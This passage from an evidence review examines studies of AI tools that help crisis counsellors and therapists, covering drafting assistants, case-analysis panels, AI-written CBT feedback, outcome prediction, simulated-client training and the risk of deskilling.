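Counsellors disagreed most about suicide and self-harm cases, where a mistake would do the most harm. Of the 56 survey respondents, 11 said the tool was most helpful in these cases and eight said it was least helpful.

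Experience may explain some of this. Nine of the 20 counsellors with less than six months' experience agreed that the tool helped them ensure clients' physical safety, compared with 29 of the 36 others. Beginners rated the tool lowest on safety. They were much more positive on other points, with 85% agreeing that it reduced their stress and 80% that it helped them frame sentences.

Two interviews suggest that the difference could come from workload as much as experience. A counsellor with more than three years' experience, who often has three clients at once, liked the tool because it proposed extra safety checks. A newer volunteer, who takes one client at a time, said of high-risk cases, "I can write a better response than waiting for the copilot." Someone with one chat open has less need of help checking their replies. Another possibility is that experienced counsellors already know which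 checks a suicidal client needs, and so may use a draft as a reminder without depending on it. With only seven respondents in the most experienced group, the survey can't separate these explanations.

The newer volunteer's point about waiting applies to everyone. A client who may be in immediate danger has to wait while the tool produces a draft and the counsellor reads and corrects it. Survey respondents complained about this delay. Some also said that the tool was less accurate at the step-by-step questions that establish how serious a risk is, and that it was of limited use in detecting suicidal thoughts.

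### Help with the case instead of the wording

The German system CAIA (Counselling AI Assistant) analyses a client's emails and leaves the counsellor to write the replies. The correspondence fills the left side of the screen, and the counsellor can open panels on the right or ignore them. For *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) recorded which panels counsellors opened over four weeks and collected the counsellors' comments.

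| Function | What it produces | Share of panel openings | Positive / negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject line | A descriptive title for an email headed "Help" | Not tracked | None |
| Counselling brief | What the client wants from counselling | 13.1% | 5 / 4 |
| Counselling history | A summary of each message | 15.0% | 5 / 1 |
| Current situation | Facts about home, work, family and health | 12.7% | 3 / 2 |
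| Social network graph | A diagram of the people in the client's life | 11.7% | 1 / 14 |
| Hypotheses | Possible patterns behind the problem | 15.8% | 3 / 7 |
| Method suggestions | Ideas for the next step in counselling | 16.8% | 8 / 5 |

The remaining openings were of two ordinary tools, one for notes and one for highlighting. The hypotheses draw on systemic counselling, which looks for causes in relationships rather than in one person. For example, the panel might show the hypothesis that a boy's truancy is keeping his quarrelling parents together.

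For six of the seven functions, the software first retrieves relevant passages from counselling literature and gives them to the language model along with the emails. The team left this step out for the social network graph because, in early tests, people mentioned in the literature had appeared in the client's graph.

Thirty-four counsellors took part. Fourteen specialised in addiction, nine were experienced in family and youth counselling, and 11 had just qualified in online counselling. Thirteen trained students played the clients. Each developed a case from a written outline and corresponded with two or three counsellors at once. The 36 exchanges contained 321 messages, for which CAIA produced 1,257 outputs.

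Counsellors opened the method suggestions and hypotheses most often and kept them on screen longest. They had one or the other open in about 26% of the sessions in which they were typing a reply, compared with 18% for the four panels that summarise facts. Steigerwald and colleagues conclude that counsellors value a tool that interprets a case and prompts them to reflect, even when they disagree with it. Counsellors' comments on the method suggestions fit this view. One welcomed "useful confirmation and fresh impulses".

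The evidence for the hypotheses panel is weaker. Seven of the ten comments were negative, and some counsellors called the hypotheses superficial or professionally unfounded. The researchers take the panel's high use despite this criticism as a sign that it stimulates thought. But they had asked the counsellors to explore the tools and record feedback, so the counsellors had reason to open the panel whether or not it helped. Counsellors also tended to open panels in the order the screen listed them, which looks more like browsing than searching for something specific. The panel's lead is also small, since an even spread across the eight panels would give each one 12.5% of the openings.

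The social network graph drew 14 of the 33 negative comments. It gave people the wrong roles and showed one institution as two. Counsellors also reported that the factual panels contained information "with no basis in the message content" and left out crucial points. They opened the graph less often as the cases went on, which suggests they noticed the errors and lost confidence in it.

The graph was not necessarily wrong more often than the hypotheses. A counsellor who sees a sister labelled as a mother can check the email in seconds, but can't check a hypothesis about why a family quarrels in the same way, particularly when the software presents it as something that "could" be true. Counsellors may therefore have left mistaken hypotheses unreported, though such a mistake could do more damage if a counsellor based several weeks of emails on it.

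Better models should reduce the factual errors. CAIA ran on Mistral Small 3.1, a fairly small open model from March 2025, because the team wanted client data to stay on its own German servers. Services with the same privacy requirements can now choose from stronger open models.

### How much each design can show

Only the Dutch trial had a comparison group, so only it could show whether a tool changed anything. It was too small to do this well, and the early loss of 25 of the first 40 counsellors may have left two groups that were no longer alike. It also measured confidence, which is an imperfect guide to quality because a counsellor may feel sure of a reply that a supervisor would have stopped.

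The Indian study shows how counsellors behave with real clients over months, which a short trial can't. But all its message data come from people who used the tool, so there is no comparison group. The 80.4% who say the tool makes them more efficient may be right, or they may be crediting it with skills they were gaining anyway. The paper doesn't report response times, which would help to show whether the tool made a difference.

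Pham and colleagues state that earlier work at the helpline showed better counselling with the tool "across 23 distinct metrics". They don't cite that work or say what the metrics were, so the claim can't count as evidence.

The CAIA team used students as clients, which allowed it to test an error-prone system without putting anyone at risk and to log every click. Using students also removed much of the pressure that leads people to skip checks. The team could have compared all 1,257 outputs with the emails to count the errors counsellors overlooked, but the published results cover only the problems counsellors wrote down.

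In all three studies, some of the researchers had a stake in the tool or the service. Four of the 113 trial's six authors work for the helpline, although they declare no competing interests. A university team in Nuremberg helped develop CAIA and then evaluated it, with funding from a German federal ministry.

The Indian study is the one with commercial ties. Swaminathan works for Benchmark Health and owns shares in it and two other health companies, Daybreak Health and Cerebral. Another author works for Coherence Health and owns shares in it, a third works for Microsoft, and the senior author co-founded two health data companies. A Vandrevala Foundation staff member is also an author. It is unclear from the declarations whether any of these companies supplied the drafting tool. The paper is fairly open about the tool's faults, and warns that asking counsellors to approve complete drafts may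 favour efficiency over their engagement with the client. But its most favourable numbers come from a survey that the helpline's leadership helped to run.

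## Do clients get better when a counsellor works with AI?

Very few studies have followed clients long enough to find out. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a review from November 2025, covers 55 papers on large language models in mental health care. Only four assessed treatment-related outcomes, such as whether patients kept up with treatment, and only two of those included people with a diagnosis. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, published in August 2026, found ten studies in which a model supported treatment, but half used written case descriptions instead of clients.

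The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial published in October 2026. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) compared feedback that AI drafted and a psychologist reviewed with feedback that therapists wrote. Clients improved considerably with both. The trial detected no difference between the two, but it was too small to show that the AI feedback was as good. It also couldn't show that either kind of feedback helped.

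### True source and stated source

The 263 participants had social anxiety disorder, a persistent fear of being judged by others. All but the waiting-list group took a nine-week course of internet-based CBT that included exercises in facing social situations they feared. In four of the six groups, clients also received written feedback about once a week, after handing in their homework.

Thirteen therapists wrote the homework feedback for one group of clients. Ten were psychology students in their final semester of clinical training, so the AI was mostly compared with beginners. For the other clients, an OpenAI model (GPT-5.1 after the first weeks) drafted the feedback, and a licensed psychologist read each draft before it was sent.

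Clients might value praise from a therapist more than the same words from an AI, so simply comparing the two kinds of feedback would mix up the quality of the text with the client's opinion of AI. The researchers therefore misled roughly half of the clients about who had written their feedback. All the clients had agreed beforehand that this might happen, and they could ask for the truth at the end.

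| Feedback the client received | Source the researchers stated | Clients | Client's own guess at the end (0 = certainly AI, 100 = certainly human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft, reviewed | AI | 44 | 22.3 |
| AI draft, reviewed | Human | 44 | 34.8 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30.4 |
| Human | Human | 45 | 58.3 |
| None, course only | – | 44 | – |
| None, waiting list | – | 43 | – |

This crossed design lets the researchers test the effects of the text and the label on the same 176 people. They estimate the effect of the text by comparing the 88 clients who received AI drafts with the 88 who received human feedback, regardless of what the clients were told about its source. They estimate the effect of the label by comparing clients who were told the messages came from AI with those who were told they came from a human, regardless of the true source.

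The label made no detectable difference to clients' symptoms or to how they rated their bond and agreement with whoever was writing to them. This is a little surprising, because 74% of the people screened for the trial had rated the treatment as more credible when they imagined a human giving the feedback. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the main barrier to AI-supported treatment may be what people expect of it rather than how well it works.

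The last column of the table weakens that argument. Clients who received AI feedback under a human label guessed 34.8 on average, so they leaned towards AI. The label moved people's guesses by about 20 points without convincing many of them, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when a client firmly believes that a machine, or a person, is writing to them. Clients also guessed only after treatment, so their results may have influenced their guesses.

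### Was the AI feedback as good?

The main outcome was clients' score on the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, with higher scores meaning more anxiety. All the groups started at about 40.

The researchers wanted to know whether AI feedback was non-inferior, meaning not worse than human feedback by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 0.30 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the starting scores was 11.07, so:

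margin = 0.30 × 11.07 = 3.32 points

At the end of treatment, clients with AI feedback scored an estimated 1.15 points higher than clients with human feedback, meaning they were slightly worse off. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −3.62 to 5.91. Non-inferiority required the whole interval to lie below 3.32, so the result did not show that AI feedback was non-inferior to human feedback.

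This doesn't mean that AI feedback was worse. The data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from nearly six points in favour of the therapists to more than three points in favour of the AI. A second analysis, using Bayesian statistics, gave a 79% chance that the difference was smaller than the margin in either direction, a 17% chance that AI feedback was worse by more than the margin, and a 4% chance that it was better by that much. A service that had to choose today could reasonably regard these odds as decent, but they are much weaker evidence than a non-inferiority trial is supposed to provide.

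The main reason is that the study stopped at 263 participants instead of the planned 480. This gave it a 50–60% chance of passing the test even if the two kinds of feedback were about equally good. Reaching 480 might not have been enough either. A rough calculation, assuming the same dropout and estimated difference, still puts the upper end of the interval at about 4.7.

Dropout makes the estimate uncertain. Only 96 of the 176 clients with feedback filled in the final questionnaire, 48 in each group. Among these, the average final score was 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with human feedback. After adjustment for starting scores, the gap was 3.12 points, almost three times the main estimate of 1.15 and close to the margin. The main analysis also uses the weekly scores of people who later left, which is generally the better method, but it assumes that those scores and the other recorded data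 account for why people left. If clients who found the AI feedback useless left before this was reflected in their scores, the true gap could be larger than the main estimate.

The secondary results don't point to harm from AI feedback. Depression and general anxiety improved about equally in both groups. Clients with AI feedback reported an average of 4.4 negative effects, such as more stress or the return of painful memories, compared with 3.7 for those with human feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the treatment.

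### Did any feedback matter?

Forty-four clients took the same course without feedback and did just as well. Their average final score was 24.4, compared with 26.2 for the four feedback groups combined. The adjusted difference was 0.96 points in favour of the clients without feedback, with an interval from −4.69 to 6.60.

This matters for the trial's main question, because AI feedback and human feedback could match even if neither helped and the course produced all the improvement. Two brands of a pill that does nothing would also come out equal in a comparison. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge that their trial's assay sensitivity, its ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one, is in doubt.

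Feedback may still help, since the interval includes a benefit of several points. Only 20 of the 44 unguided clients completed the final questionnaire, and people who get through nine weeks of exposure exercises alone are probably unusually determined. Hlynsson and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis which found that human guidance was slightly better than automated guidance at improving symptoms and keeping clients in treatment.

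The trial does show that taking the course was better than waiting. Clients in the five treatment groups finished 13.64 points below those on the waiting list, whose scores barely changed. That is a large effect, and even the smallest effect in its interval is an improvement of more than nine points.

Other features of the trial limit what a service can take from it:

- The team registered the trial publicly on 9 April 2026, in the month recruitment ended. The paper describes the margin as pre-specified, and an ethics authority had approved the study a year earlier, but a late registration can't assure outsiders that the researchers settled the analysis before they saw data.
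- The researchers excluded people with a significant risk of suicide, a suicide attempt in the previous three months or severe depression. Even so, 11 participants (9.8%) reported suicidal thoughts on the final questionnaire about negative effects.
- The recruitment material mentioned AI, which may have put off the people who would mind it most.
- Carlbring has received honoraria from OpenAI within the past three years. He and Andersson also edit the journal that published the trial, although neither had a part in its peer review.

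The psychologist who reviewed the AI drafts changed none of them, so clients in those groups read unedited AI text, and the trial in effect compared a model's writing with that of therapists. The trial didn't test whether the drafts needed no correction or the review was too light to find faults. The paper also doesn't report how long the reviews took. A therapist usually spends around 20 minutes a week on each client's feedback, so saving time is the main practical reason to use such a system.

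### AI between the sessions

Clients can also use AI between sessions with their therapist. The Limbic Care app guides them through exercises the therapist has set. For example, a client can describe a worrying thought and test it against the evidence in conversation with the app instead of on a worksheet. Therapists choose the exercises but don't approve the app's individual messages, so they supervise the AI less closely than in the Swedish arrangement.

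*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) reports on the app's use in group CBT at five services of NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for anxiety and depression. Therapists offered the app to all 244 patients in 11 groups. Compared with the 94 patients who kept to worksheets, the 150 who took it up had a recovery rate 25 percentage points higher and a dropout rate 23 points lower, and they attended about two more sessions.

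Patients chose whether to use the app, which could explain most of the difference. Someone who downloads an app to do extra homework is probably more motivated, or less depleted, than someone who doesn't. The two groups had similar depression and anxiety scores at the start, and the researchers adjusted for these and for gender and sexual orientation, but they had no measure of motivation. The timing may also have biased the comparison, because therapists introduced the app in the first session. A patient who quit therapy right afterwards had little chance to start using it and would have counted as a dropout in the worksheet group.

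Habicht and colleagues also found that patients who completed more exercises in the app recovered more often. The correlation was weak (0.18), and improvement could have led patients to do more exercises, since people who are starting to feel better find it easier to do them. By the sixth week, only 19% of the app's users were still using the materials. Most of the researchers worked for Limbic, the company that makes the app. They call for a randomised trial, but they also calculate that the app generates £228 of value per patient by assuming it caused the whole improvement.

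The advantage in symptoms disappeared when participants were assigned to the app at random. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a six-week trial among members of the public with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Participants with Limbic Care opened their materials 2.4 times as often as those with a digital workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on them, but symptoms fell by a comparable amount in both groups. These participants had no therapist, and the app might help more when a group and its leader expect the homework next week. Still, the trial gives reason not to treat time spent in an app as a sign of recovery.

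A smaller study of the same arrangement, *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, gave students a chatbot between weekly group sessions for four weeks. Few dropped out and most liked it, but the study was a pilot of whether the arrangement was workable, so it can't establish whether the chatbot helped students get better.

### Warning the therapist that treatment is failing

Therapists tend to be too optimistic about their clients' progress and are particularly bad at predicting which clients will get worse. A tool that spots these clients early could improve outcomes without writing any messages, as long as the therapist then changes their approach.

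Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm have built a careful test of this idea. Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2025), in *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial*, describe a model trained on more than 6,000 earlier patients in internet-based CBT. It predicts the result of treatment from data such as weekly symptom scores, homework reports and the messages between patient and therapist. The therapist sees the prediction as a colour, which Karolinska Institute's *Evaluating Clinical Routines for ICBT* explains:

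| Colour | Prediction | Instruction to the therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Likely to succeed | Consider spending less time on this patient |
| Yellow | Too uncertain to guide treatment | None |
| Light red | Likely to fail | Consider changing the treatment |
| Dark red | Very likely to fail | Change the treatment |

The trial includes 401 patients with depression, social anxiety or panic disorder. The researchers randomised therapists as well as patients, so each therapist works either with the tool or without it for all their patients. As a cover story, the researchers told the therapists without the tool that their group was testing a more intensive form of supervision. Both groups of therapists therefore believed they were in the experimental group, which should keep disappointment at being a control from affecting their work.

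The main comparison covers only patients the model marks red, because they have the most to gain. The model makes predictions for patients in both groups, but therapists in the control group never see the predictions. Bjurner and colleagues will also check whether patients marked green do worse, which could happen if their therapists see the mark and spend less time on them.

The trial's registry entry from early 2026 lists no results and shows the trial as active but closed to recruitment. CenterWatch's *Evaluating Clinical Routines for ICBT* gives an estimated completion date of 31 December 2025.

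A similar tool has already been tested in England. *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback* (Hisler, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised therapists at an NHS service in Berkshire to work with or without predictions of whether each client would improve. The final analysis included 51 therapists and 1,034 clients (the abstract's figure of 2,394 includes clients for whom the tool could make no prediction). Clients whose therapists had the tool completed slightly more activities, but their depression and anxiety fell no faster.

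Clients with a poor forecast may have benefited a little. They were an estimated 5% more likely to show a reliable improvement in depression if their therapist could see the forecast. But this was an exploratory finding on one of four clinical measures, and the same analysis found no such benefit for anxiety. The company behind the treatment platform ran the study and presents this result more prominently than a single exploratory finding deserves.

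The tool's first forecast was poor for 63% of the clients, so it gave therapists little help in deciding whom to attend to first. The therapists also had few ways to act on a poor forecast, because they mainly supported clients through messages of about 150 words every 10 to 14 days. Hisler and colleagues suggest that phone calls might give them more ways to respond. The Karolinska tool requires a change of treatment for the patients at highest risk, so its trial should be a better test of whether prediction helps when the therapist has to respond.

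### Does the human add anything?

If AI feedback works as well as a therapist's, a service will ask why it should pay a psychologist to read the AI's feedback. Trials of stand-alone chatbots, such as Therabot, can show whether AI helps people on its own, but they can't show what a counsellor adds because no counsellor takes part.

Limbic's latest trial, reported in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), compared AI directly with therapists. It randomised 227 people to a live session with a licensed CBT therapist, a general-purpose language model, or the same model with Limbic's clinical reasoning software added. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts on a standard scale of CBT competence, without knowing who had conducted each session. The models with Limbic's software scored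 higher than the therapists, and 43% higher than the models without it. Participants rated the AI and the therapists about equally.

This is a more demanding test than rating single messages, because the therapist or model has to follow a conversation and respond to surprises. But competence ratings measure how a session is conducted, and the randomised part of the study didn't test whether anyone was less depressed weeks later. Emora Health, a care provider, reports in its blog post *AI Outperformed Therapists* that all the sessions took place by text and only six therapists conducted the human ones. A text-only format favours the model, and six therapists are too few to represent the profession.

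Rollwage and colleagues report that in everyday use of the app, some of it alongside NHS therapy, 52% of people with the most exposure to the clinical software recovered, compared with 33% of people with less. Users' own behaviour largely determined their exposure, so this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier NHS study.

Another British company, ieso, kept people involved but gave them a smaller role. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) tested its programme for anxiety, in which AI delivered conversations that clinicians had mostly written in advance. A clinician assessed each client at the start and was available when needed, and research staff phoned every two weeks. Clinicians spent an average of 1.6 hours per client. Anxiety fell by 5.4 points on a 21-point scale. This result was non-inferior to face-to-face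 CBT, but narrowly missed non-inferiority to CBT by typed messages (p = 0.06).

The company drew those comparison patients from NHS records and matched them to its participants on their characteristics, so hidden differences between the groups could explain part of the result. No group used the programme without the assessments and phone calls, so the study does not show whether the human support kept people using the programme, as Palmer and colleagues intended, or whether the programme would have done nearly as well without it.

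Research on other kinds of work gives some reason to doubt that a person working with AI necessarily does better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.23). They tended to do better than both when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it when it was right.

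Combining people and AI also reduced performance when the task was to decide something, such as whether an image was fake, but gave relatively better results when they created something together. The Swedish arrangement, in which a psychologist only approves or rejects drafts, looks more like a decision task, whereas a counsellor who rewrites half a draft is creating something. I would be cautious about applying this finding to therapy, though.

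Few of the results came from creative tasks, the experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and none could capture a relationship that develops over months.

The evidence still lacks a trial that randomly assigns clients to a counsellor working alone, an AI system working alone, or a counsellor using that same system, and then measures whether they get better. Comparing the third group with the first would show what the AI adds, and comparing it with the second would show what the counsellor adds. The Swedish trial had no group that received unreviewed AI feedback. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, randomised 90 young adults to a chatbot, to peer counsellors whom the researchers presented as AI, or to no treatment, but had no group in which counsellors and the chatbot worked together.

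Even in such a trial, average symptom scores might not show the human's main contribution. The psychologist in the Swedish study changed nothing, so an unreviewed group would have received the same messages. But the study had only 88 clients, each with at most nine weeks of feedback, which makes fewer than 800 drafts. If one draft in a thousand were dangerous, a trial of that size could easily contain none. The study also excluded the clients for whom a bad message would be most dangerous.

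## Do counsellors learn from AI or lose skills to it?

A counsellor can catch a dangerous AI draft only if they know what a good reply would contain. AI might strengthen or weaken that knowledge, depending largely on when the counsellor uses it. A trainee can use a practice tool to write to a simulated client and get comments on the replies, whereas a drafting tool writes part of the reply while a real client waits.

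Practice with feedback seems to improve at least one skill in the short term. It is much less clear whether drafting tools cause deskilling, which means losing the ability to do something unaided by relying on a tool. The evidence on deskilling consists of counsellors' reports about themselves and measurements from another profession.

### Practising on a simulated client

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* by Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested CARE, a Stanford training system that shares its name with Sahar's drafting tool. In the Stanford system, one language model plays the client, following rules drawn from experienced counsellors, such as responding to encouragement with doubt. A second model comments on the messages the trainee has sent, explaining what to aim for at that point and suggesting another wording. According to Stanford HAI's *Using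 AI To Train Peer Counselors* (2024), the team planned these comments with three psychotherapists. They then trained the model on feedback that GPT-4 had drafted and experts had corrected for 400 support conversations.

The 94 participants had some background in fields such as psychology or nursing, but less than a year's counselling experience. Each had a 10-minute text chat with one simulated client, practised for 20 minutes with a second, and took a 10-minute test with a third. During practice, a random half could read feedback as they went along, while the others had none. Everyone took the test unaided. Software then labelled each message, and the researchers compared the first chat with the test.

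| Share of the trainee's messages containing | Change after practice alone (percentage points) | Change after practice with feedback (percentage points) | Chance of a gap this large if feedback had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 0.1% |
| A strong reflection of what the client said | +1.4 | +3.7 | 32% |
| A strong question | +2.4 | +6.6 | 30% |
| A poor suggestion | −5.9 | −5.5 | 91% |

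Only empathy shows a clear effect of feedback. The direct comparison between the groups, which is the fairer test, showed no clear difference in questions or reflections. Louie and colleagues still credit feedback with improving both skills, because the gains were statistically significant only in the feedback group.

The drop in empathy after practice alone doesn't necessarily mean practice does harm. All the trainees met the three simulated clients in the same order, and the last was less open about feelings, which may have led trainees to ask for information instead of showing empathy. The clients also resisted advice but didn't respond differently to empathy. Trainees therefore had a reason to give less advice, and both groups did, but only the feedback gave them a reason to show more empathy.

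The scoring somewhat favoured the feedback group because the feedback model and the scoring software were trained on the same expert comments. This meant these trainees were practising what they would be scored on. Some trainees thought the feedback emphasised empathy too much. One participant with experience of addiction work would have called child protection services about a case, and found the AI's focus on empathy "a little scary". Another, told to improve six of seven replies, worried about becoming "a generic text counselor".

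The study had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether CARE works better than role-play with a fellow student. It also included no suicidal clients and no follow-up test weeks later.

### Confidence is a poor guide

Practice without feedback made trainees more confident in their listening skills, by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7, although their measured empathy fell. Louie and colleagues ranked all trainees on confidence and performance. In listening skills, this group's confidence ranked 11.6 percentiles below its performance before practice and 5.7 percentiles above it afterwards. The group that received feedback showed no clear shift, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance, so feedback may not keep confidence in line with performance.

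The weakest quarter of trainees overestimated themselves the most. Some of this is a statistical effect, because the bottom quarter also includes capable trainees who had a bad ten minutes. Still, a service will learn little about whether a tool has improved trainees' skills by asking them.

### What randomising each session can show

A second Stanford study used a spoken version of CARE in a graduate psychotherapy course for five weeks. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, by Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), compared four ways of reviewing a practice session. Students reflected on either the whole session or particular replies, with or without AI feedback.

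With only 25 students, an ordinary trial would have put about six in each group. A micro-randomised trial instead draws a new activity at random after every session, so the same student can try several. Students had a median of seven draws each. In simplified form, the calculation is:

effect of an activity = average result after sessions assigned to it − average result after sessions assigned to the reference activity

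The comparison was with reflection on the whole session without AI feedback. The activity after each session was chosen at random, so keen students or easy clients don't systematically favour one activity. The design is good at showing what helps straight away, but it can't show whether five weeks with the tool produced better therapists, since most students did a mixture of activities and nobody went without the tool.

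Students rated AI feedback combined with reflection on particular replies as the most useful activity, at 5.90 out of 7 compared with 4.61 for the reference activity. Yet in the next session, the share of their messages with a strong question was about 13 percentage points lower than after the reference activity. The researchers suggest that students were trying techniques the software didn't score, which is possible. Fewer questions can be an improvement, as the counsellors in India who deleted them from drafts evidently thought. The difference may also be due to chance, because it was one of 12 comparisons and its interval (−25 to −1 points) only just excludes zero.

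A software fault also affected 48% of the sessions assigned to whole-session reflection, so some students never saw the questions. This weakens every comparison with the reference activity.

Students' use of the AI's wording is more encouraging. The tool showed its alternative beside the student's own reply, then prompted the student to explain how the two differed and write a new version. In 17 completed exercises, students blended the two replies ten times, copied the AI's five times and kept their own twice. This is a small sample, but the exercise does require students to write a reply before they see the AI's. With a drafting tool, the counsellor sees the AI's reply first and may not have to write anything.

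### What counsellors say about drafting tools

At the Indian crisis line, 69.6% of the counsellors surveyed agreed that the drafting tool had improved their skills, but 55% of those interviewed worried about losing skills. These results don't necessarily conflict, because only the interviews included people who avoided the tool, and a counsellor can learn good phrases from drafts while fearing dependence on them. Pham and colleagues didn't measure skill, so we can't tell from their study whether counsellors gained or lost it.

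Counsellors with less than six months' experience were the most positive about learning from the tool, averaging 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.57 among those with more than three years. The difference is small. Beginners have more to learn from a well-worded draft, but the Stanford results suggest they may also be poor judges of whether they have learned it.

Beginners are more at risk of never developing a skill than of losing one. One interviewee feared that by relying on the tool, "I will not really be able to develop my own skills" for a later move to phone calls, where counsellors can't pause for a draft. Another counsellor used a separate AI tool for quizzes and role-plays, and felt it had improved their knowledge. Because the same person can use AI both for drafts and for training, any effect on skill would be hard to trace to one tool.

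### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The centres used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it.

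Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years' experience on average. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

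The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. It compared two periods of about three months, and other things changed between them. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

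A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not a clear improvement on the first.

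The trial doesn't refute the Polish finding, because a rough calculation from the trial's interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five points. The two studies also measured different situations, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would offer little reassurance to a counsellor who uses AI drafts in chats and answers the phone without them, because this pattern is closer to the Polish one.

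AI may also help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies. But they studied only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result.

### Does the comparison hold for counselling?

Deskilling could be milder in counselling than in polyp detection. Finding a polyp is mainly a visual task, whereas a counsellor has to understand a person and decide what to say to them, and these skills may fade at different rates. Counsellors also choose when to request a draft, and many rewrite it, which keeps them practising in a way that watching for a marker on a screen may not.

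Other differences suggest that the risk of losing skills is greater in counselling. The polyp detector only marks a spot, and the doctor still does the rest of the examination, but a drafting tool can write the whole reply. A hospital can track each doctor's detection rate because a laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma. Counselling has no equivalent test of whether a counsellor should have asked about suicide, so a decline in skill could go unnoticed for years. Many crisis volunteers also have months of experience rather than decades, so they have less skill to fall back on.

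In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "deskilling" is partly the wrong word. When a tool reliably takes over a task, people practise that task less and turn their attention elsewhere, as they did with calculators. A counsellor who spends less effort on phrasing might listen more closely. They consider this shift unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

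### Why lost skill weakens the check

Those abilities matter more in counselling than the calculator comparison suggests. The draft for the woman who had given away her dog didn't ask her directly about suicide. To notice this, the volunteer had to think of the missing question, which is much the same work as writing the reply. Someone who has often asked clients that question will probably notice when it is missing, but someone who has mostly approved drafts may have learned to see a draft like this one as a good reply.

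In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) similarly suggests that a doctor can check a marked spot on an image quickly, but that checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis because no trial in the review tested it.

People can often judge a reply they couldn't have written themselves, at least when its errors are visible in the text. A volunteer doesn't need to be a skilled writer to reject a draft that recommends sleeping pills. Omissions are harder to notice because the draft contains nothing to object to.

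Deskilling is also hard to notice while the tool works. If most drafts are good, a counsellor who has lost skill will still send good messages, and the loss will show only when a draft is wrong or doesn't appear. Some counsellors in India reported slow or blank drafts, so they sometimes had to work without one.

### What a proper test would measure

A trial would need to test counsellors without the tool. It could randomly assign new counsellors to work with a drafting tool, without one, or without one but with regular practice on simulated clients. All would answer unfamiliar simulated clients unaided at the start, after several months, and some weeks after the tool had been withdrawn. Each counsellor would have to stay in one group throughout. If the same people alternated between aided and unaided chats, reliance on the tool could lower their unaided results and make the tool look more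 helpful than it is. The Polish researchers raise this possibility about colonoscopy trials in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues.

Raters who don't know which group each counsellor was in could score the replies, but the trial should also record objective facts, such as whether the counsellor asked about suicide after a warning sign. In a separate task, counsellors would review drafts with planted errors and omissions, and the trial would record how many they caught. Comparing the two tasks would show whether counsellors who can no longer write the reply themselves also miss more faults, which is the main link the safety argument relies on. Confidence ratings would show whether counsellors notice any decline in their own skills.

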